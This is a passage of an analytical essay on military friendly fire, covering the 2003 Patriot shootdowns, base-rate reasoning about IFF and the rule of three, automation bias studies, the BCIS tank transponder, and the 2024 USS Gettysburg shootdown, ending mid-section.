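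The summary did not explain how trained operators could mistake a jet for something much faster. Hawley (2017) offers an explanation in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer type of interceptor that uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of its flight. There was no missile to find, and the interceptor hit White's aircraft, which was nearby.

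The two accounts differ on whether the centre meant to fire and whether the radars were tracking the jet. Hawley's account has the advantage of explaining the missile's speed, and he had read the inquiry's documents and talked to its members. But in 2007 he too had written that the system misclassified the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the causes of these incidents.

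Any explanation based on a false track also has to account for why two batteries reported it. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the MIT physicist Postol, showed how two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode could generate a "ghost" missile. This is a guess, as Postol acknowledged, but it fits Hawley's mention of interference. If he is right, the second battery's report should have added almost nothing to anyone's confidence, because one radar's pulses would have caused the other's error.

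### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

According to the Defense Science Board's review of the whole campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days over or near some 60 American and allied Patriot batteries. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

The Board found that Mode 4, the system meant to identify friendly aircraft, had "performed very poorly". Mode 4 had also done badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The unclassified summary gives no failure rate, but even a low one would have left many friendly aircraft that didn't answer. If Mode 4 had worked on 95 percent of sorties, it would still have failed on about 2,050 friendly sorties during the campaign, and at 99 percent it would have failed on about 410. A battery that treated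 silence as a sign of a missile would have met dozens of silent friendly aircraft for every real missile.

The software therefore had to distinguish aircraft from missiles almost perfectly by how they flew. Even if it detected all nine real missiles and raised a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of friendly sorties, it would still produce 41 false alarms, and only 18 percent of its "missile" labels would be correct.

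| False alarms per million sorties | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 41 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 49 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 99% |

The third row shows what happened, if only the two shootdowns count as false alarms. Hawley (2007) gives the same result as an error rate, counting two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, as fratricides. (The 18 percent in the first row is instead the share of labels that are right.) The software's own precision must have been lower than 82 percent, since Postol's title refers to "numerous" false missile targets and the batteries did not fire at all of them.

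The average also combines two kinds of missile with different results. Nine of the ten tracks that American crews engaged as ballistic missiles were in fact ballistic missiles. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. If an enemy fires no missiles of some type, every detection of that type is a false alarm, however good the sensor is. The RAF inquiry's criticism of the generic criteria follows from this. Broad criteria protect a battery from a missile type that intelligence has missed, but including each type that Iraq did not have added to the risk of hitting friendly aircraft without helping to stop enemy missiles.

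### How many sorties would prove it safe

To reach 99 percent precision in the same conditions, the system could raise only about 2.2 false alarms per million sorties, about one twentieth of the rate at which Patriots shot down friendly aircraft. A test would need a great many sorties to support a claim that a system had achieved this.

If the chance of a false alarm on each sortie is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent sorties without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no false alarms can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would give that result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest *p* they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is no higher than 2.2 per million would take about 1.4 million sorties without a false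 alarm, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole campaign. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 2.1 million.

The rule also shows that a war without false alarms is only weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. If the 41,000 sorties of 2003 had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still have been as high as 73 per million sorties. At that rate, another war of the same size would produce about three false alarms, and precision would be 75 percent.

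These figures assume that the sorties are independent and that the test resembles the next war. Both assumptions are doubtful, and if the sorties are not independent, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A transponder that loses power cannot reply for the rest of the flight. A battery without its Mode 1 codes lacks them for every aircraft, and every battery with the same software uses the same loose definition of a missile. Suppose that sorties come in groups of 20 that fly the same route past the same battery on the same night, and that all 20 pass or fail together. Then 1.4 million sorties count as only about 68,000 independent ones, and a record with no failures puts the upper bound on the rate at 44 per million instead of 2.2.

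McCarthy's thesis makes the related objection that such calculations treat the events that start an accident as independent. In practice, an organisation often drifts towards higher risk over time, so that several safeguards weaken together. The Tornado case fits this description. The missing codes, the absent communications suite and the isolated crew were all signs that the battery had gone to war before it was ready.

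Counting observations instead of sorties does not help. The Defense Science Board pointed out that one aircraft may pass many batteries, so Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A test could collect observations much faster than sorties, but the permitted error rate per observation falls in proportion, and repeated observations of one aircraft are even less independent than separate flights.

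Simulators are the only practical way to generate millions of sorties, but all of those sorties share any mistakes the programmers made about transponders, interference and the way pilots fly. According to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004), Patriot's testers had only one flight simulator for the operational test before the war, so the Army could test only one battery at a time. Testing a single battery could not have revealed an error that arose between two batteries and a command centre, as the one over Karbala did.

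Whether 99 percent is the right target depends on which harms a commander counts. A ballistic missile that gets through may kill far more people than a mistaken shot at an aircraft. If it would do ten times the harm, a crew minimising expected harm should fire at any track with more than a 9 percent chance of being a missile, and even the 18 percent precision in the first row would be good enough. But this calculation omits what happens after a mistake. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so Hawley judged that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed stopping. Two false alarms had deprived the coalition of most of its missile defence, and a commander who counts that loss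 will want a much higher precision.

### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004, the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, was worried about crews who watched a screen for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He had seen what he called an absolute trust in automation.

Hawley traced that trust to problems that began long before 2003. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not account for it. Everyone assumed that the operators would catch the errors, but no test had checked whether they could. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units adopted a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging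 early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's inquiry found that training consisted of rote drills, and that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little preparation. Routine personnel assignments made this worse by putting inexperienced people in key crew positions.

Psychologists call the result automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Hawley warned against reading the term as a personal failing. The crews did what the Army had taught them. The Army had not told them that the software confused aircraft with missiles, so they had no reason to doubt it, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check it with. An operator in that position adds almost no protection, and Hawley called an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

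Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automation in air defence, to no effect. After the war, a member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened in it. But other sources support the main points. The RAF inquiry also wrote that crews learned to trust the system and had little training in spotting false alarms, and the Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war in Iraq.

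### The case for automation

The same Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine intercepts, and the ninth probably succeeded too. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed all nine. No missile that Patriot engaged harmed anyone. Iraq also fired missiles that Patriot did not engage. A spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that the batteries had left six alone because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). However, an Army history did not fully account for the missiles that Patriot let pass, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Patriot's performance was still strong, and it depended on fast, automated decisions.

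If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Hawley himself accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary in such attacks, and the Defense Science Board also said that heavy missile attacks would require it.

In 2003, though, Iraq fired its missiles a few at a time while many friendly aircraft were flying. A Patriot engineer told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly any friendly aircraft would have been that high, and a few false alarms would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot applied those rules at altitudes crowded with aircraft, which was an extreme base-rate shift. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units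 not to use automatic mode, but they began using it against the Scuds in 1991.

The need for speed also varies with the target. It is a good argument for automation against ballistic missiles, so it is relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the radars mistook the aircraft, or something else, for a missile. It is a much weaker excuse for the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and working communications, narrower criteria or a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft without letting any Iraqi ballistic missile through.

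### What the Army and the RAF changed

Some repairs were simple. The RAF inquiry's reviewer called for every aircraft and a control authority to exchange an IFF challenge and reply after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would come on for any failure of the Tornado's IFF. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. The US Army announced satellite radios for battalion command centres and better software for classifying tracks. It later tested a larger command post so that, as Hawley put it, firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van.

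In 2006 the Army tested that command post with new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reported that fratricides and the conditions behind them were "still all-too-frequent". He also described enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that the new version required more expertise from some operators than the Army's training standard provided.

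Later test reports repeated this finding for more than a decade. In tests of the next two software versions, DOT&E judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. In a review written after tests in 2014, DOT&E said that there was no money to fix the training and that management "has decided to accept the risk to the operational test assessment". DOT&E repeated the finding in its 2017 report and listed training among Patriot's "long-standing shortfalls" in its 2018 report. The equipment had improved by then, with software that included Mode 5 and measures against false tracks and was at least as effective overall as the previous version.

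Hawley attributes the difference to bureaucracy. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme's manager has to produce a plan to correct it, and evaluators track its progress. When a test exposes a fault in training, evaluators can inform the responsible commands but cannot require a plan from them.

Two of DOT&E's unfinished recommendations in 2017 bear directly on the 2003 shootdowns. One was to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which the office had already suggested in 2004. The other was to run a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, to check whether the Army's models of such missiles were right. A Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003, and the Army had still not run this test by 2017.

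Some changes lasted. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, that trainees learned to question its classifications, and that the Air Force still controlled its authority to fire. But courses were not much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

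According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army had stopped using automatic mode by August 2026 because of past fratricides, though the system still has it. If Hawley's account is right, avoiding automatic mode would have prevented the launch over Karbala, because nobody there meant to fire. It is much less certain that it would have saved the Tornado, because, according to the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and chose to launch. In semi-automatic mode the software still classifies the tracks, sends the IFF challenges and recommends what to shoot.

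## Identification aids for ground troops

The Patriot crews of 2003 had an IFF system, though it often failed. American tank crews in the 1991 Gulf War had no such system. They identified vehicles by eye or through thermal sights, and their guns could hit a target well beyond the range at which they could identify it. According to GAO, 61 percent of the friendly-fire incidents in that war were between ground forces.

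*Fratricide*, Larsen's 1994 monograph from the US Army's staff college, describes a night attack early on 27 February 1991 in which an infantry company lost its place because its commander had changed vehicles and left his satellite navigation set behind. Iraqi soldiers hit some of the company's Bradley fighting vehicles with rocket-propelled grenades, which could do only light damage. An American tank platoon saw the hits through thermal sights, mistook them for enemy tanks firing, and destroyed three Bradleys, killing five soldiers and wounding 24. In the Army's inquiries into such incidents, soldiers often said that an identification friend or foe (IFF) device like the Air Force's would have prevented them.

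### A transponder for tanks

The Army started a programme that year to build one, the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how it worked. When a gunner measured the range to a target with his laser, an antenna aligned with the gun sight automatically sent an encrypted query at 38 gigahertz. A friendly vehicle with a working set sent back an encrypted answer, and the gunner saw or heard "friend". If the answer was invalid or none came, he got "unknown" and had to decide by the usual procedures. The Army required the process to add less than a second to an engagement.

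In Larsen's account, the early design had a third reply, "possible friendly", for an answer from the right direction but the wrong range. The query spread up to 22.5 mils (about 1.3 degrees) either side of the aim, so at 2,000 metres it covered a strip nearly 90 metres wide. In a close fight, a gunner aiming at an enemy could get a friendly reply from a nearby vehicle.

The alternatives to BCIS were cheaper but easier to exploit. The Army had already issued small infrared lights, which anyone with the right night-vision equipment could see, and cloth panels, which an enemy could copy. Cruz's *Fratricide in Air-Land Operations* (1996) explained that BCIS also worked better through smoke and rain than lasers or infrared devices.

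According to the trade website Army Technology, the Army announced in 1995 that BCIS had met its performance requirements and exceeded some of them. The announcement concerned how well one vehicle fitted with BCIS could recognise another. How often a crew would meet a fitted vehicle in battle depended on how many sets the Army bought.

### What partial fitting does

The first plan was for 1,520 sets. GAO's *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993) noted that the Army had sent over 2,300 Abrams tanks, 2,200 Bradleys and tens of thousands of trucks to the Gulf. The 1,520 vehicles with sets would be protected only from each other, because a crew without a set would be as likely as before to shoot at them. Friends without a set would be "at least as subject to friendly fire as before".

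A crew with identification equipment gets "unknown" from any friend without a working set. Larsen counted 3,977 tanks, fighting vehicles, helicopters, guns and other major weapon systems in a typical heavy corps, so 1,520 sets would have covered 38 percent of them. He also gave BCIS a performance rate of 90 percent. If that means nine in ten friends with sets answer correctly, about 34 percent of all friends would do so, and the crew would get "unknown" from about two friends in three.

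Suppose that such a crew queries 100 vehicles, half of them hostile, and that no enemy can fake an answer. About 17 of the 50 friends reply. The other 33 stay silent, as do all 50 enemies, so an "unknown" is hostile 60 percent of the time. The table compares this with other levels of fitting, and with a battlefield where only one vehicle in ten is hostile.

| Friends that answer | Chance that an "unknown" is hostile, if half of all vehicles are | Chance if one in ten is |
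|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 34% (1,520 sets in the corps) | 60% | 14% |
| 90% (every vehicle fitted) | 91% | 53% |
| 98% | 98% | 85% |

With 1,520 sets fitted, a crew learns little from an "unknown" result. A "friend" reply is still valuable, but a crew can get one only if both vehicles are fitted. If fitted and unfitted vehicles mix at random, the shooter is fitted in 38 percent of friendly encounters and the target has a working set in 34 percent, so both conditions hold in about 13 percent.

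Because the share of encounters protected grows roughly with the square of the number of sets, the first sets bought add the least protection. Ignoring breakdowns, raising the share of the force fitted with sets from 10 to 20 percent protects another 3 percent of encounters, while going from 80 to 90 percent protects another 17 percent. An army that tests the sets by buying only a few will therefore tend to see little benefit.

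Commanders can do better than random mixing by giving the sets to units that will fight side by side. Larsen recommended planning for this and saving the sets for risky operations, such as when two friendly forces converge. But allied and Marine units would probably have no compatible sets, and BCIS did not work with fixed-wing aircraft, which had killed nine of the 35 Americans who died by friendly fire in the Gulf. A crew that had learned in its own division that an "unknown" nearly always meant an enemy would be badly wrong to assume the same near allied or Marine units.

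### The price of fitting everyone

The obvious remedy was to fit nearly every vehicle. Estimates of what that would cost varied widely, partly because they covered different things.

| Estimate | Sets | Total | Per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1993 | 1,520 | up to $100 million | up to $66,000 |
| Reduced order, 1994 | 200 | $25 million | $125,000 |
| Extra sets for a trial, 1995 | 115 | $23.4 million | $203,000 |
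| Army estimate for its first-priority force, 1995 | 6,400 | $250–300 million | $39,000–47,000 |
| Lifetime cost to 2025, estimated in 2001 | 16,414 | $918.5 million | $56,000 |

Small orders cost more per set, and the lifetime figure includes more than the purchase price. Cruz put the cost lower, at roughly $20,000 per unit, but still thought it might be prohibitive. According to GAO, by 1995 the Pentagon and the Army doubted that BCIS was affordable or cost-effective enough to field fully.

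GAO had advised the Army to wait until it knew whether BCIS would fit its long-term plans. The Pentagon answered that without BCIS, American forces might go ten years or more without a substantial improvement in identifying vehicles. Both concerns were reasonable, because buying early risked wasting money on equipment the Army would soon discard, while waiting meant every crew would keep using the sights it had in 1991.

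The lifetime estimate comes from *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System*, an audit by Gimble, Ugone and colleagues for the Pentagon's inspector general. At the time, the Army planned to start with 1,169 sets for one division, the 4th Infantry. Inside Defense reported that the inspector general wanted production halted until the Army could show the programme was affordable. In December 2001, StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001) listed BCIS among 17 programmes the Army had ended to pay for its planned high-technology force. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) shows no development money for BCIS from fiscal 2002 onwards, after a total of $123.9 million.

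The Army cancelled a device that had passed its tests, and the published reasons concern money. But the price per vehicle also determined how many vehicles would carry a set, and therefore how likely an "unknown" was to be a friendly vehicle without one.

The successor, the Battlefield Target Identification Device, had the same difficulty. In April 2003 its maker, Raytheon, said that it could identify friendly vehicles more than three miles away, in under a second and with over 98 percent accuracy. But if only half of a force's vehicles carried the device, and 98 percent of those answered, 51 percent of friendly vehicles would still not answer. Five years later, Army Technology asked why such devices were taking so long to reach the front. The U.S. Army did field thermal panels and infrared lights for vehicles from 1995, as described in its *Technology continues to combat friendly fire casualties*.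 Soldiers on foot had less. Armed Forces Journal complained in *Fix combat ID* that they still lacked an objective way to recognise friends after an American unit in Afghanistan killed one of its own, Corporal Pat Tillman.

### How people treat an "unknown" reply

GAO's "at least" allows that BCIS might have made matters worse for vehicles without it, if gunners took "unknown" to mean "enemy" and fired sooner than they would have with no aid. Ignoring the reply would be just as wrong. Under the rule for silence given earlier, an "unknown" multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 1.5 in the corps with 1,520 sets and by 10 in a force where 90 percent of friends answer, so a gunner who treats the two cases alike must be wrong in at least one.

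Psychologists began to study such aids while the Army was still developing BCIS. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues at Cameron University in Oklahoma showed students slides of terrain at nearby Fort Sill and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer, which was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group. At all three accuracy levels, students more often followed the aid when it was wrong than rejected it when it was right.

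The same group's next paper, *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), seems to show the opposite. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, participants tended to rely on themselves, even though they spoke well of automated aids. Some had to choose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or on the aid's. This differs from deciding whether to accept advice about a particular slide, so one person could easily rely on the aid while searching and still refuse to let a reward depend on it.

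In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that students initially trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and made students rely on the aid more, even when they should not have. An army that only explains why a transponder sometimes fails to respond may therefore increase its soldiers' trust in the device without making them any better at judging it.

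In those experiments the aid reported a target as either "present" or "absent". With a transponder system, "friend" is nearly certain to be right, but "unknown" may mean almost anything. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this case in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). In a simulated combat task, 24 participants decided which targets to shoot, first without help and then with an aid that replied "friend" or "unknown". At one setting of the aid, 67 percent of "unknown" targets were hostile, and at the other, 80 percent were. Every participant used both settings, but the experimenters told only half of them these percentages.

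If half of the targets are hostile, those percentages mean the aid gets no answer from half of the friends at the first setting and a quarter at the second. The odds that an "unknown" is hostile are then two to one at the first setting and four to one at the second. A participant should therefore need less visual evidence than usual before firing at an "unknown", and less still at the second setting. To test this, the researchers measured response bias, which is how readily a person calls a target hostile, as distinct from how well they can tell the targets apart.

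Participants who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted their bias to its reliability more appropriately than those who were not. So people treat "unknown" as some evidence of an enemy, but not proof, and they are poor at judging how much weight to give it when they haven't been told the aid's reliability. The study compared two groups of 12, and it doesn't show that the informed group reached the best possible threshold.

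Participants who trusted the "unknown" reply more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict how much they relied on it. People can apparently know how reliable a machine is and still act on a general feeling about it. Briefing the Patriot crews on their system's reliability might not have been enough, since they had learned to trust it without question.

### Showing reliability on the display

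A briefing on an aid's reliability also goes out of date. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson showed the aid's reliability on the display, where it could change from one target to the next. Participants in a combat simulation relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the reliability of that identification than when the two were separate. They also distinguished targets better with a random mesh of coloured dots than with a pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still pictures, this advantage appeared only at lower reliability levels.

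More recent experiments find that people still defer too readily to AI advisers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to classify briefly shown images as enemies or civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Because the advice was random, they were wrong to rely on it even when a reversal happened to produce the right answer.

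In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a much larger and more varied group, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI.

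Confidence displays have had mixed results outside the military. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li et al., 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could last after the AI was gone. A person influenced this way is no longer an independent check on the AI. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li et al., 2024) examined AI whose displayed confidence did not match its accuracy. Users had trouble noticing the mismatch and made worse decisions because of it. When told about it, they noticed it but then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

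Like the 2009 experiment, these results show that what people are told about a machine changes how they use it, but they give less reason to think the change is an improvement. None of the newer experiments tested the "unknown" reply that results from a silent transponder, so the evidence on that still comes mainly from one Canadian group's studies with small samples.

The participants in these experiments judged pictures or simulated targets. Many were students, and nobody was exhausted or under fire. Trained soldiers might well recognise vehicles better. But fear probably makes judgement worse, as with the air defence gunners who had just come under attack in exercises, so a frightened tank crew may take an "unknown" reply as stronger evidence of an enemy than a student does. The experiments are better evidence that people misjudge such replies than of how often soldiers would fire because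 of them.

Disclosure was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in war, because the experimenters had set the correct figure themselves. In the field, the fitted share and the base rate can both change within an hour. A display set for a fully fitted force in an even fight would correctly show a gunner a 91 percent chance that an "unknown" is hostile. If the unit then moved in beside a corps with 1,520 sets, in an area where only one vehicle in ten was hostile, the true figure would be 14 percent, but the display would still show 91 percent until someone corrected the setting.

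## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the shootdowns of 2026

An "unknown" label also misleads when the shooter's identification equipment has failed without the crew realising. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a fighter and the other narrowly missed, but nobody died. The *Gettysburg* carried a much later version of the Aegis system that the *Vincennes* had in 1988. It was the most advanced working cruiser of its class, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

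The Navy published a heavily redacted report of its investigation a year later. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. They also wrote that the ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks.

### The night of 21 December

The *Gettysburg* ran air and missile defence for a strike group, the warships around the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to take over the fight against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. The *Gettysburg* arrived four days later. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, uses the redacted report to reconstruct the night of the group's first strike on Yemen. Its times are in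 UTC. In local time, the shootdown came early on 22 December.

- 18:15: The *Gettysburg* reports that it has lost Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft exchange positions and tracks.
- 18:17: Strike aircraft take off for Yemen, all with working Link 16.
- 20:03: The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. An E-2D radar plane tracks eight more threats approaching the ships, and some of the strike aircraft join the defence.
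- 21:09: Two ships each fire at an incoming missile.
- 21:51: The last strike aircraft are back on the carrier. Two fighter patrols, the tankers and the E-2D are still flying.
- 23:23: The *Gettysburg* detects two approaching tracks.
- 23:24: The ship announces that it is engaging and fires at the leading track. About 40 seconds later it fires at the other.

Air Force Times reports that both shots came about a minute later. The first target was an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets and was coming in to land on the carrier, at 2,000 feet and 300 knots. Its two crew members saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. They ejected after it turned towards them.

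The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet after its motor had burned out. AP reported instead that the ship had stopped this missile shortly before impact. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

### What each fault did to the picture

By 1993, the American armed services accepted that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. The report added that the services would need a composite picture from many sources. The *Gettysburg* had the means to build one, with its own radar and IFF, Link 16, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

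TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' findings on what went wrong with these sources. The table's last column is an inference from how such systems work.

| Source | Fault | Effect on the crew's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Frequent outages, one of about three hours that evening, and a problem with aircraft's reports of their own position | Friendly aircraft could not reliably tell the ship who and where they were |
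| IFF | Stale replies on the display | A reply could appear where the aircraft used to be |
| IFF | Missing Mode 5 replies on the display | A friend that had answered looked like an aircraft that had stayed silent |
| IFF and CEC | Replies not matched to the shared radar tracks | A friendly reply could reach the ship without marking any track as friendly |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed | The ship could lose a track, along with the identity already assigned to it |
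| The E-2D | Radar trouble | The ship had a weaker outside check on its own picture |

Mode 5's encryption doesn't help a crew whose display fails to show genuine replies. The mismatch with CEC was a failure of data association, the same step that had failed on the *Vincennes*. The equipment on the *Vincennes* had probably matched a reply to the wrong aircraft, while on the *Gettysburg* a reply might not be matched to any aircraft.

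### Why the crew trusted the display

When an IFF display stops showing replies, it looks the same as it would if the approaching aircraft were not answering, so the failure is less obvious than a blank screen.

The faults were also intermittent. According to Shukla, the ship's log for the previous week averaged eleven Mode 5 "casualties" a day. The Navy formally reserves that word for faults that will take more than two days to fix, so most of these entries were probably shorter failures. In the five hours before the shootdown, the IFF failed and needed a reset five times, about twice the week's average rate. A fault that clears after a reset is easy to dismiss, but a system that needs a reset every hour will probably fail again soon.

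Nobody reported those five failures up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF, so officers on other ships had reason to assume that the *Gettysburg* did. The control room also changed watch while the aircraft were returning to the carrier, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction (The Washington Times, 2025). Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

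That belief affects how a crew interprets a missing reply. By the rule for silence given earlier, a crew that starts with a 10 percent chance that a track is hostile could raise its estimate to 85 percent after a missing reply if 98 percent of friends' replies reach the display. The estimate could rise only to 18 percent if half of them do. The *Gettysburg*'s operators apparently treated the silence as if nearly all replies were reaching their display, when many were not.

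A crew can catch such a fault by checking the display for an aircraft it already knows is friendly. Suppose the crew thinks there is a one in 20 chance that its IFF display has stopped working altogether, and then sees no reply beside a known friend. A working system would miss that reply only 2 percent of the time, so the chance that the display has failed rises to about 72 percent. The crew could have used the E-2D or the ship's own helicopter for this check. Because the fault was intermittent, though, they would have had to repeat it just before firing.

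### How two fighters became missiles

Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. This belief did at least as much harm as the missing replies, because a crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are flying has little reason to look for one.

The crew had a poor idea of which aircraft were still in the air. It had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and these did not include the fighter patrol plan. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air defence staff attending the rehearsal. Later that night the captain was "surprised" that strike aircraft had joined the defence and called his superiors to voice concern.

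He also had good reason to expect missiles. The group had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A jet landing on a carrier descends towards the ships, and a cruise missile also comes in low. But most anti-ship cruise missiles fly much faster than 300 knots, and the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The operators still saw them as unknown contacts, and within about a minute the ship was firing at them as missiles.

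Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar coverage to protect the helicopter. When it detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. If he is right, the ship lost the jet's identity along with its track, as can happen when a fighter flies behind a mountain.

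Eyer also wrote that another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy had published anything. The investigation later confirmed the reduced radar coverage, which makes his account of the lost track plausible, but his claim about the stuck message is harder to check.

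### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what the group had taken for a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The command arrangement made this easier. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgment unless a superior objects. This saves time when missiles are arriving, but the subordinate also goes ahead if the superior is confused or nobody hears the objection. Authority was also split between an officer on the carrier, who controlled the fighters, and the *Gettysburg*, which controlled the missile defence, so the people who knew most about the jets did not control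 the missiles.

People were unsure that night what the *Gettysburg* was firing at, the two ships gave aircrews conflicting information, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Eyer wrote that someone on the carrier announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to get through.

Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He had only about 40 seconds after the first launch to grasp what was happening and get an order through, which is very little time. The rest of the five-minute delay made no difference to either jet, though it left the third aircraft at risk. The delay is better evidence of how slowly the group corrected an error than of why the *Gettysburg* fired.

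### Failures that share a cause

The ship's IFF, Link 16 and CEC appear to give the crew three separate ways to recognise a friend. If they fail independently, the crew should almost never lose all three at once.

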